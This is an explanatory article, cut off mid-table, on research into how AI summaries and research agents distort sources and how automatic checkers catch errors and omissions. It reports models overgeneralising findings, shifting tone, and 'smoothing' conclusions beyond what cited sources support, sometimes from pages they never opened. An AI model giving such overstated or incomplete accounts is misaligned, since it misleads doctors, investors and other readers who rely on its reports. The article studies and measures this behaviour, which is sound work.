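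The original supports every word of the summary in only two rows, the halved risk and the missing strokes. A faithfulness check could in principle catch the other distortions, but catching these two requires a coverage check.

The sentence about the diabetes drug, which Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote, has both faults. It widens the claim by dropping the doses and the 26 weeks, and it calls the drug safe, although the paper's conclusion did not mention safety. It also leaves out the finding that the drug had no effect on body mass index.

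### How often models widen a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee collected ten models' summaries of 100 full medical articles and 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, 4,900 summaries in total. They classed a conclusion as "generalised" if it was in the present tense, described a whole category instead of the people studied, or recommended an action. For some models, they compared a plain request with one that included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies".

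Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries of those abstracts had one.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Across the models, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). The interval is wide, and the effect clearly depends on the model, since DeepSeek got much worse and Claude somewhat better. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may encourage it, but they did not test this. Asking the models to work step by step made no significant difference. Setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, to zero instead of 0.7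 cut the odds by 76%.

They also compared models with people, using summaries of the same 100 articles that medical experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles, while the models' summaries had 4.85 times the experts' odds of a generalised conclusion. The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is too strong for an odds ratio. If 20% of the experts' summaries were generalised, their odds would be 0.25. The models' odds would then be 1.21, or 55% of summaries, which is less than three times the experts' share. The experts were also writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have done worse.

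Much of the measured overgeneralisation may reflect changes in verb tense. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the results for the older models by type of change, for eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that changed the past tense to the present. Writing "does not" in place of "did not" would mislead few readers.

Generalizing from the people studied to a whole category is more serious, and it was also common. On the plain request, GPT-4 Turbo did this in 25.5% of its summaries and Claude 2 in 6.5%. Unrequested advice was rare, at 0.5 to 5%, and in six of the eight combinations the models removed advice more often than they added it.

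One possible cause is that models rate sweeping statements as more credible than people do. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that models rated scientific conclusions higher than both laypeople and scientists did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred unqualified statements for reporting science, while people clearly disliked them.

### Tone and emphasis

A change of tone is harder to measure than a missing condition. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to label 1,000 Amazon reviews and their summaries as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the review's in 14.5 to 16% of cases for three models and in 34.5% for Microsoft's small Phi-3 mini. For news interviews the range was 21.9 to 26.2%.

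These models, which include GPT-3.5, are now old. In September 2025, Alessa and colleagues gave figures for two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B, to their peer reviewers. The rates were higher, about 27% for reviews and 42 to 46% for interviews, but both models are small by current standards.

Some of these changes are probably labelling errors. GPT-4o mini's labels agreed with the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its errors on a review and on the summary were independent, the two labels would differ in about

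2 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 14.7%

of cases even if no summary changed the tone, which is close to the rate for the three better models. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a review that is hard to label tends to have a summary that is hard to label, so the real noise should be lower. Complete reversals between positive and negative made up only 1.6 to 4% of the review summaries.

One of the paper's examples is debatable. A customer calls a Samsung tablet fun and useful, complains about the storage, speakers and battery, and finally returns it. GPT-3.5's summary keeps one line of praise, lists most of the faults and mentions the return. The label changed from neutral for the review to negative for the summary, but negative seems a fair label for the review too.

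Pastorino and Moosavi studied 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 models wrote of BBC articles. They called a summary "framed" if it pushed one interpretation of the events, for example by using loaded words or assigning blame. Three GPT models voted on each summary, and experts labelled 320 of them to show how often the votes were wrong. The correction for those errors counts each summary voted "framed" as 0.778 of a framed summary and each one voted "not framed" as 0.163. If the models voted half the summaries framed, the corrected estimate of the framed share would be 0.5 × 0.778 + 0.5 × 0.163, or about 47%.

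By this measure, people framed 31% of their summaries of health and science stories and about 53% of those on politics. Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often framed a higher share than people did, and nearly all of them did so on politics. Smaller models often framed a lower share, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation.

The label describes only the summary, not how it differs from the article, so a summary of a slanted article can be labelled "framed" even if the model distorted nothing. Comparing the model's summaries with human summaries of the same articles partly deals with this. But the correction assumes that the voting models make the same mistakes on human and machine writing, which the 320 labels can't confirm because they cover only machine summaries.

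### Results from 2026

Newer models still summarize less accurately than people, though they write more smoothly. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, asked people to rank human summaries against those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. The human summary ranked higher in 66 to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the type of text. On five-point scales, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. Someone who chose the summary that reads better could easily pick the less faithful one.

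The most recent figures concern research reports that AI systems write by searching the web and drawing conclusions from many sources. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) looked for "smoothing", which means stating a conclusion more definitely than the cited documents allow. They extracted each report's main conclusions and used one AI agent to search the cited documents for support and another to search for limits and contradictions. A model then scored each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The table gives results for five commercial systems on one of the four sets of questions.

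| System | Score of 3 or more (material) | Score of 4 or 5 (severe) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

The Claude models did worse here than the GPT models, the reverse of the ranking in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. The tasks are very different and the models are newer, so a good record on abstracts may be weak evidence that a model will do well on research reports.

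The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. A person independently scored 73 of the conclusions and gave a 3 or higher to only 62% of those the model had scored 3 or higher. Two people gave the same score only 58% of the time, though their scores were almost always within one point of each other.

Part of the problem is that the systems opened few of the pages they cited. Luna opened 19% of them and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. They worked mostly from search snippets, which had a median length of 585 characters for Luna, so a limitation stated in the body of a paper may never have reached the model.

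Singha Roy and colleagues then gave the two models the full documents and told them to match the strength of their claims to the evidence. Material smoothing fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone helped much less. Asking a model to be careful can evidently work, at least when the request is about the strength of its claims and the model has the text it needs.

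### Do readers decide differently?

A summary can change a decision without containing an error. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) tested this with 300 company filings and 297 earnings calls. GPT-5.4 mini summarized each document to about 4% of its length. Two other models then read the original or the summary and judged whether the company's prospects were good, neutral or bad.

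The models changed their verdict on 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls when they read the summary instead of the original. They also changed it on 7.0% of the filings and 5.7% of the calls when they reread the original, so the summary accounts for roughly 20 to 25 percentage points.

Missing context explains some of the changed verdicts. Caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues added the missing context to summaries that had changed the verdict, the original verdict returned in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of random or routine facts restored it in only 16 to 19%. Asking the summariser to keep each fact with its context cut the share of changed verdicts on filings to 21.2%. The share for earnings calls fell to 22.1%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

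The readers in that study were models, so it can't show what an investor would do. The experiments with people concern shopping and public debates. In the published version of the framing study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the reviews. The experiment had 70 participants, and the researchers had picked summaries with extreme changes of framing, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*

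Those summaries had turned neutral or negative reviews positive. In the July 2025 figures for the four older models, only about 4% of Amazon summaries did that. If the 32-point effect applied only to that 4%, purchases overall would rise by about 0.04 × 32 ≈ 1.3 points. A larger share of summaries made positive reviews neutral, which would presumably reduce purchases.

The university's own article distorts the result in two of the ways described above. It opens with the claim that "customers are 32% more likely to buy a product" after reading a chatbot's summary. The gap is 32 percentage points, which makes them 62% more likely (84/52 ≈ 1.62). The opening also omits that the summaries were selected as extreme cases. The article mentions this further down, but a reader who stops at the first line would think the effect applied to any summary.

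*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined whether reading the original text corrects the impression left by a misleading summary. The researchers showed 278 people four Amazon products, each with an AI summary and a set of customer reviews, in varying order. They had rewritten the summaries by hand so that each product had a positive and a negative one, and the summary contradicted the reviews half the time.

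On average, a summary moved people's attitudes 0.64 points towards its verdict on a five-point scale. By the study's estimates, a negative summary moved the average reader by about 1.5 points if it came before the reviews and by about 0.6 if it came after. Reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when a summary and the reviews conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews. So the original can undo much of the damage, but only for people who go on to read it. Participants said they found the reviews more helpful than the summaries, and they often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

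*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports a larger experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results on four public controversies. Some also saw an AI summary that emphasised either benefits or harms. Their attitudes, intentions and support for policies moved towards the summary's stance, compared with people who saw no summary.

The experiments show that a slanted summary can sway people, but not how often ordinary summaries do, because in each one the researchers selected or wrote summaries with a definite slant. Measuring how often this happens would require giving people a random sample of summaries and comparing their choices with those of people who read the originals.

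### When is leaving something out a distortion?

Every summary leaves some things out and gives others more weight, so a change of emphasis isn't a fault in itself. One peer reviewer of Alessa and colleagues' paper objected that such changes might be "reasonable editorial judgment", and that nobody could tell whether the models were worse than human summarisers without comparing them. The researchers replied that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The editor in charge of the reviews was not convinced, writing that "if this were true, there would be no point in summarization."

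A human baseline helps, and Peters and Chin-Yee used one, as did Pastorino and Moosavi. But people also distort findings, as shown by the headlines that don't mention a study was done in mice. If human writers leave out a vital condition half the time, a model that does the same still produces misleading summaries.

Lee and colleagues test whether a summary leads to the same decision as the original. This addresses the problem directly because it ignores omissions that don't affect the decision. But it treats the original as correct, and a company's filing may bury bad news under pages of optimism. A summary that made the bad news more prominent would change the decision for good reason. The researchers' most careful method checks competing drafts against the filing. A commercial forecasting product predicted share returns slightly better from that method's summaries than from the full filings.

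A more useful test is to put the missing fact back and ask whether the reader would then give up, or be less sure of, a belief the summary gave them. Restoring "in mice" would have this effect, because a reader who expected a treatment for people would stop expecting one. Restoring the laboratory's name would change nothing. Restoring the past tense in the sentence about coffee wouldn't change most readers' beliefs either, although Peters and Chin-Yee count the switch to the present tense as an overgeneralisation.

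The test also shows why nobody can settle every case from the two texts alone, since the harm from an omission depends on what the reader needs to know. If the summary leaves out that the diabetes drug had no effect on body mass index, the omission matters little to a doctor who wants to lower a teenager's blood sugar, but it matters a lot to a parent who hopes the drug will also help with weight.

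## Can automatic checkers catch distortions and omissions in a summary?

Omissions are harder for an automatic checker to judge than unsupported claims, which mislead a doctor and a parent alike. Whether an omission matters depends on what the reader needs, and the checker usually has no information about that.

### Four ways to check a claim

Suppose a paper reports that "in mice, the compound slowed memory loss over 12 weeks", and the summary reads "The compound slows memory loss."

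An entailment model takes two texts and estimates how likely the second is to be true if the first is. The checker compares each sentence of the summary with the whole paper, or with one passage at a time, and flags any sentence with a low score. A result in mice doesn't strictly entail the general statement, but an entailment model could easily pass it because removing a phrase usually keeps a sentence true. For example, if a dog slept in the garden, then a dog slept. Checking one passage at a time adds another risk, because the paper may mention the mice only in its methods section and later report that the compound slowed memory loss, which would seem to support the summary.

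A question-answering checker generates questions from the summary, answers each one from both the summary and the source, and flags any answers that differ. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) gives QAGS and FEQA, both from 2020, as examples. The question "What does the compound slow?" has the answer "memory loss" in both texts, so the summary passes. The program wouldn't ask which animals the researchers used, because the summary doesn't mention any.

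An atomic-claim checker splits the summary into its smallest statements and checks each one separately. *CHI* (2026) traces this approach to FActScore, a 2023 system that checked statements from biographies against Wikipedia. Splitting helps when one detail in a long sentence is wrong. It doesn't help with "The compound slows memory loss", which is already a single claim, and it can do harm if the checker splits the paper too. If "the compound slowed memory loss" is separated from "the animals were mice", the first statement appears to support the summary.

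The last design gives the paper and its summary to a general-purpose language model and asks it to judge the summary. Atasoy and colleagues told their judges to write a reason and then copy out the shortest unsupported phrase in the summary, or write "none". A judge that has the whole paper can connect the result with the mice in the methods section, though it may still decide that the summary is close enough. It can't report a pure omission in this format, because a summary that leaves out two patients' strokes, for example, contains no phrase about them to copy.

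According to Liu and colleagues, current checkers detect coarse errors such as a swapped name or an inserted "not", but shifted quantities, reversed causes and reordered events are still hard to detect reliably.

### How accurate are the checkers?

The usual benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, combines 11 datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. Its test set has 29,320 claims. The score is balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both kinds of claim:

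balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims passed + share of unsupported claims flagged) / 2.

In November 2026 the best systems scored about 79.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. One of them is GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson (2026), the founders of the company that sells it, describe in *GauntletScore*. It splits a claim into parts, asks separate models about each part, and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. It scored 0.06 points higher than the best single model, with a margin of error of about one point either way, so the two are tied.

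The table compares GauntletScore with two of its component models when each judged the whole claim in one go. Recall is the share of unsupported claims that were flagged.

| Checker | Recall, all datasets | False positive rate, all datasets | Recall, news summaries | False positive rate, news summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 77% | 18% | 58% | 5% |
| Model A alone | 67% | 11% | 37% | 3% |
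| Model B alone | 66% | 12% | 33% | 2% |

The news summaries are the most relevant because they contain several sentences and are mostly right, often with one wrong detail. Model A missed nearly two-thirds of the unsupported ones. GauntletScore did better, mainly because it checked one sentence at a time, which exposed errors such as two swapped sides or a wrong quantity. But only 57 summaries were unsupported, so GauntletScore's recall could easily be ten points higher or lower.

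Balanced accuracy understates the problem of false alarms. In the largest dataset, RAGTruth, models wrote texts from supplied documents, and 7.8% of the claims were unsupported. GauntletScore flagged 91% of those (about 1,150) but also 15% of the supported claims (about 2,280). Across the benchmark, a rule that compared the numbers in a claim with those in the document rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones.

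Judges have improved on difficult summaries. *FaithBench* (2024) collected summaries on which earlier detectors had often disagreed, and the detectors it tested were right only about half the time. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) gave newer judges examples that people had annotated, and the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) also found that the leading general models did best when their instructions included a few examples.

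Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the benchmarks' labels. Atasoy and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two older collections of news summaries, where the models matched the original labels 86 to 89% of the time. When two of the researchers judged disputed cases again, the models' accuracy rose to between 90 and 96%. The rise is probably overstated, because the two researchers could see the models' explanations while deciding, and nobody rechecked the cases where both models agreed with the label. In the larger collection, even a checker that passed every summary would match 81.6% of the original labels.

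Judges also seem to need fewer flags than small entailment models. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) set each checker's threshold so that no more than about 15% of medical summaries would contain an unsupported sentence that it hadn't flagged. Across five datasets, GPT-5-mini had to flag 8 to 24% of summary sentences to meet that target, while an entailment model had to flag 40 to 74%. GPT-5 wrote the labels, which may have favoured GPT-5-mini. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had to flag only 15 to 17% on the two datasets where the researchers tried it, so any such advantage can't explain the whole gap.

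None of these scores shows how often a checker would catch the missing "in mice". *CHI* similarly criticizes the single scores that many checkers give, because a summary with three wrong names gets the same score as one with three wrong numbers.

### Hotel blurbs

The travel site Trivago uses AI to write one-line "highlights" from hotel descriptions. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) compared automatic scores for 120 highlights with the share of people who found an error in each. A correlation of 1 would mean the checker ranked the highlights exactly as people did.

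A recent entailment model did best, with a correlation of 0.67. Counting how many of the highlight's words also appeared in the description came close, at 0.63. An older entailment model had a correlation of only 0.08, so knowing that a checker uses entailment doesn't help much in judging how good it is.

Word counting probably succeeded because of the kind of error in the data. In one test item, a highlight said a hotel in Dubai had views across the Hudson River, an error that counting words easily catches. Counting words would not catch the distortion in the mouse study's summary, because almost every word of that summary comes from the paper.

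The researchers also had people and language models mark the exact words that were wrong in 496 highlights. Two groups of people each made a total of about 320 marks. GPT-4o made 556, often giving nonsensical reasons, and Google's Gemma 3 made 178. OpenAI's o3-mini marked very little, but the words it marked usually did contain factual errors. Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that language models are unreliable evaluators for this task.

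The human marks are a poor standard, though. Only 24% of the annotators passed the attention checks, and when the company's own experts reviewed 60 of the marks, they found no error in 32. So o3-mini's low number of marks may have been closer to the truth than the comparison suggests, while GPT-4o's excess looks even worse. For shorter descriptions, GPT-4o's marks overlapped with each human group's marks about as much as the two groups' marks overlapped with each other. The paper states that no model reached the human level of agreement, which is true only for the longer descriptions.

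### Radiology reports with known changes

Researchers can avoid relying on unreliable labels by planting the changes themselves. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) replaced words in scan reports with alternatives that changed the meaning, such as "severe" for "mild". Six models then wrote plain-language summaries of the original and altered reports. GPT-5, acting as judge, listed the differences between each model's two summaries, and a program searched that list for the planted change and counted a miss if it wasn't there.

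| Type of word replaced | Misses, summaries by GPT-5-mini | Misses, summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Certainty, such as "no evidence of" | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Descriptors, such as "substantial" | 21.2% | 23.6% |
| Disease | 8.1% | 11.7% |

Of the words the paper highlights, "suspicious" had the worst results, with GPT-5-mini missing it in 24 of 46 cases. This fits the distortions in other summaries, which tend to keep the main finding but drop its qualifications.

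Paschali and colleagues attribute these misses to the summarising models, but their method can't separate three possible causes. The summary may have left out the changed word, or the judge may have overlooked it when it was there. The search program may also have missed correct reports, because it looked for the planted words and close variants of them. If a summary turned "substantial" into "big", and the judge reported that "big" had become "small", the program could have recorded a miss even though the judge had caught the change. A person would have to read the summaries behind the misses to find out which cause was most common.

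Two radiologists independently rated 105 of the cases. The judge agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. Its F1 scores, averaged over the possible answers, were 0.55 and 0.56, compared with 0.53 between the radiologists. But on most questions, the radiologists' agreement with each other is a very low standard. They scored between 0.46 and 0.54 on the three yes-or-no questions, where two people giving unrelated answers would score about 0.5 if they said "yes" equally often. They agreed somewhat better, at 0.61, on how well a summary reflected the planted changes.

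### Why omissions need a second pass

A faithfulness check starts from the summary, so finding omissions takes another pass that starts from the source. In the question-answering design, the checker generates questions from the paper and looks for the answers in both texts. For example, "In which animals did the compound slow memory loss?" has the answer "mice" in the paper but no answer in the summary, so the checker detects the omission.

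The second pass is much longer because a summary may contain five claims and the paper 200. A good summary should leave out most of the paper's claims, but without a filter for importance, the checker would report nearly all of them as missing.

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, built three coverage checkers along these lines. Their entailment version splits both texts into atomic statements, discards source statements that are irrelevant to the user's question, and tests the remaining ones against each other. With r statements in the response and s in the source, the number of tests is

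2rs + s(s − 1).

With 5 statements in the summary and 200 in the source, the program makes 41,800 comparisons. Of these, 2,000 are between the summary and the source, counting both directions, and 39,800 are within the source. The comparisons within the source let the program merge duplicates and work out which statements missing from the summary already include others.

When people reviewed 50 outputs, the simplest checker, a language model that received everything at once and listed the missing facts, was fully correct in 88% of cases. The question-answering version scored 66% and the entailment version 48%. On longer texts the simple version sometimes failed to match a fact with a paraphrase of it, and its quality varied more from one model to another. All three versions use the user's question to decide what is relevant, which works for "When was the bridge built?" but gives very little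 guidance for "Summarise this paper."

Bedi and colleagues tested checks for unsupported claims and for omissions on the same medical documents. To find omissions, a judge scores each source sentence for importance and for how likely it is to be missing from the summary. The program shows the sentence to a reviewer only if both scores are high enough. In a set of hospital discharge summaries, a reviewer would have to check about 8 flagged sentences for unsupported claims but about 236, or two-thirds of the patient's record, for omissions. For short documents, the omission check flagged 26 to 29% of the source.

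Much of this comes from how omissions are defined. In the discharge records, 61% of the source sentences were labeled as important and missing from the summary. That is nearly 220 sentences per patient, more than the summaries could include at about 36 sentences each. Hospital records are also repetitive, and about a fifth of the flagged sentences repeated something already flagged.

In a trial, three clinicians highlighted 50.4% of omissions without the program. With it, the clinician highlighted or the program flagged 79.0%. That figure includes flags the clinician ignored, and clinicians independently highlighted only about half of the flagged omissions. The share they highlighted themselves rose to 60.3%, a gain that could be due to chance.

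### Learning what matters from past summaries

In medicine, omissions are worth this effort because they may be more common than false statements. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 unsupported statements in 147 AI-written summaries of patient charts.

Lin and colleagues use doctors' summaries to determine what is important, rather than asking a language model. They had GPT-5-mini mark which sentences in the records of 5,000 hospital stays were reflected in the doctor's summary, then trained a smaller model to predict which sentences would be reflected for new records. The checker keeps the 100 sentences that a doctor would most likely have included, and a language model tests whether the AI summary covers each of them.

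Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 patients. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4% of the candidates from the checker that learned from past summaries as meaningful omissions, compared with 33.2% for a similar checker that asked GPT-5-mini to judge importance. Both clinicians confirmed 28.4% and 6.8%, respectively. Learning from past summaries clearly helped, although only one clinician confirmed about half of the first checker's meaningful omissions. Each candidate came with an AI-written note about its context, which may have influenced the clinicians. The checker's recall is unknown because measuring it would have meant reading about 580 sentences per patient.

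The method also learns the habits of the people whose writing it is trained on. If doctors have always left something out, the model learns to treat it as unimportant. A checker trained on news headlines about Alzheimer's research might well do the same with "in mice".

### COVERAGE-TRACE

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes the source instead of searching the summary. If someone replaces "mice" with "monkeys" throughout a paper, a summary that mentions mice no longer fits the paper, while one that mentions no animal fits about as well as before.

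A language model can measure this fit. Given a source x and a summary y, it assigns a probability to each token of the summary, based on the source and the tokens before it. The average of the logarithms over all T tokens is

ℓ(y | x) = (1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The program calculates this for the original source x and the altered source x′, with the summary fixed, and takes the difference:

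Δ = ℓ(y | x) − ℓ(y | x′).

Suppose the average for the summary with "in mice" falls from −1.20 to −1.35, so Δ is 0.15. If that summary has 20 tokens, it has become about 20 times less likely, since e^(20 × 0.15) is roughly 20. For the summary without "in mice", the average might fall only from −1.25 to −1.26, so Δ is 0.01. The omission score is −Δ, which is higher for the summary that left the mice out (−0.01 versus −0.15). To depend less on one choice of replacement, the researchers average Δ over up to three, such as monkeys, rabbits and dogs.

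The test used 80 matched pairs of summaries from a collection of meeting transcripts. Both summaries in a pair had the same source, but one stated a particular fact and the other left it out or made it vague. For example, one pair differed in whether "nearly three quarters" or "a large share" of primary schools were doing well. The table gives the range of AUROC across four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

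| What the program did | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Averaged up to three replacements of the fact | 0.764 to 0.825 |
| Used one replacement | 0.713 to 0.779 |
| Used one replacement meant for a different case | 0.533 to 0.553 |
| Deleted the fact | 0.731 to 0.787 |
| Deleted unrelated text | 0.493 to 0.527 |
| Used one replacement and subtracted the effect of harmless rewording | 0.591 to 0.624 |

Shuffling the replacements among the cases or deleting unrelated text brought the score close to chance, so the program responds to the chosen fact rather than to just any change in the source. Deleting the fact worked about as well as using a single replacement, and it doesn't require inventing a plausible alternative.

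The last row shows the results of a test of whether the program responds to the fact's meaning or only to its wording. The researchers replaced words in the source with synonyms and subtracted the resulting change in likelihood from Δ. With this adjustment, a randomly chosen summary that omits the fact scores above a randomly chosen one that states it only about 60% of the time. For every model, the adjustment removes more than half of the single-replacement method's advantage over guessing, though the comparison isn't exact because four pairs had no usable rewording.

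In one case, changing "simple" to "straightforward" in the source put the two summaries in the wrong order. Much of the signal evidently comes from summaries repeating the source's words. If a summary wrote "three in four" for "three quarters", it would cover the fact, but the program might count it as an omission. The adjustment is somewhat harsh, since a summary that copies the word "mice" does mention the mice. But good summaries often paraphrase, so the unadjusted figures are probably too optimistic for ordinary use.

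The best method that only compares texts was an entailment model, which scored 0.640. It tested whether the summary supported the chosen fact, the direction needed to measure coverage. COVERAGE-TRACE clearly beat it before the adjustment, but the researchers did not test any leading commercial model as a judge. An automatic check found construction errors in 12 of the 80 pairs, though excluding those pairs changed the main results very little.

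COVERAGE-TRACE also requires someone to name the fact in advance. It can test whether a summary depends on the mice, but it can't identify the mice as the important detail. Once someone has named the fact, they can also ask a language model directly whether the summary mentions it. This tolerates paraphrase better and doesn't require access to token probabilities.

For medical research, an editor could prepare much of the list beforehand: who or what was studied, how many there were, for how long, and which side effects occurred. A checker using this list would at least always check whether the summary mentions that a study was done in mice. It would miss anything the editor hadn't thought to include, such as a freezer failure that spoiled half the samples.

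## How can an edited document be checked against its original?

An edited document should usually keep nearly all of its original. If someone asks an assistant to fix the grammar in a lease, every clause should still mean the same thing afterwards. A checker can compare the two versions and look for changes the user didn't request. This requires less judgment about which facts matter than checking a summary, which should leave out most of its original.

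### How a diff works

The usual tool is a text diff, which compares two versions line by line. Suppose an assistant tidies a four-line list of ingredients:

| Line | Original | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 g butter | 800 g butter |
| 2 | 150 g sugar | 150 g sugar |
| 3 | 3 eggs | 300 g flour |
| 4 | 300 g flour | 3 eggs |

The program looks for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of lines that both versions contain in the same order, with or without other lines in between. Let L(i, j) be the length of that series for the first i lines of the original and the first j lines of the edited version. It is 0 if i or j is 0. Otherwise,

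L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1 if line i of the original equals line j of the edited version, and

L(i, j) = the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1) if the lines differ.

The program fills in the values from the top left:

| | 800 g butter | 150 g sugar | 300 g flour | 3 eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **200 g butter** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **150 g sugar** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **3 eggs** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
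| **300 g flour** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The last value is 2, so the program can treat two lines as unchanged. One is the sugar and the other is either the eggs or the flour. If the program keeps the eggs, it marks the old butter and flour lines as deleted and the new ones as added. The flour line only moved, but it is marked the same way as the butter line, where the amount quadrupled.

Some diff programs recognise moved text, and many highlight the changed words within a line. But they compare characters, not meanings, so they mark "0.2 kg butter" as a change from "200 g butter". If an assistant rewords every sentence of a lease, the diff marks almost the whole document, and a one-digit change to the notice period, from 30 days to 90, is hard to find. If the assistant changes only that digit, the diff shows it, but a similarity score barely moves, because in a lease of 15,000 characters more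 than 99.99% are still the same.

### Comparing records instead of lines

A structured comparison first turns each version into records. For a recipe, a program would record each ingredient's name, amount and unit. It would then convert the amounts to common units, match the ingredients by name and report the fields that differ. If only the butter had changed, from 200 g to 800 g, the program would report just that change.

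Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, wrote such comparisons for 52 kinds of document. Their score for recipes gives 40% of the weight to ingredients, 40% to steps and 20% to tips. They say a change from 200 g to 800 g of butter can severely lower the score, but this must depend on the length of the recipe. In a recipe with ten equally weighted ingredients, one wrong amount can lower the score by at most 4 points out of 100. For checking a recipe, the list of changed fields is more useful than the score.

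Each kind of document needs its own parser, and the comparison can't detect changes to anything the parser skips. If a recipe parser ignores notes, the checker will miss the deletion of a nut warning from them. Ordinary prose is harder to parse. A program can extract the rent and the dates from a lease fairly easily, but it takes more work to record that the landlord may enter only after giving notice.

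*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable structured checks are for office files. The researchers created 210 editing tasks for spreadsheets, text documents, slides and PDFs. Each task has its own program that checks whether the requested change was made and whether specified other parts, such as worksheets outside the edit, are intact. A doctoral student inspected 128 results and agreed with the programs on 122. The programs had wrongly passed three of the others and wrongly failed three. The researchers also damaged correct files in 180 ways, and the programs detected 174 of them.

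These figures are much better than those for summary checkers, but the task is easier. Whoever wrote each program knew what the edit should change and what it should preserve. Some of the planted faults were missing or corrupted files, which are easy to detect. A file could also still pass if an assistant damages a part that nobody listed for protection.

### Wikipedia's edit classifiers

Wikipedia has used software to judge edits for many years. Almost anyone can change an article, and in late 2022 people edited about 16 pages per second. The site keeps the previous version of each page, so a classifier can always examine what changed. Volunteers called patrollers review suspicious edits and revert the bad ones.

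ClueBot NG, a bot on English Wikipedia, scores each edit with a neural network and automatically reverts vandalism. In *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), a Wikipedia discussion page, one of its developers wrote that the bot removed over 50% of vandalism at a false positive rate of 0.25%. If 500 of 10,000 edits were vandalism, the bot would correctly revert more than 250 of them and wrongly revert about 24 of the other edits. The developer said most of the wrongly reverted edits were poor in some way and shared traits with vandalism, though a few had no such traits.

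ORES, a later system, ranks edits for patrollers. It uses lists of rude and informal words, along with facts about the page, the edit and the editor. Such detectors have long used the time since an editor's first edit and the number of warnings the editor has received.

A team that included researchers from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, described a successor in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023). Like some classifiers that screen code changes, it is diff-aware. It splits edited paragraphs into sentences, pairs each old sentence with a similar new one, and treats any sentence without a partner as removed or inserted. Language models score the changed, removed and inserted text, and a final classifier combines these scores with the size of the edit, the language and facts about the editor.

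Trokhymovych and colleagues tested it on edits from one week in July 2022, treating the edits that someone had reverted as the ones it should flag. The table compares it with ORES and with a rule that flags every edit by an anonymous user. The precision figures are for a threshold that catches 75% of the reverted edits.

| Method | AUROC, all editors | AUROC, anonymous editors | Precision, all editors | Precision, anonymous editors |
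|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every anonymous edit | 0.75 | 0.50 | 7% | 24% |
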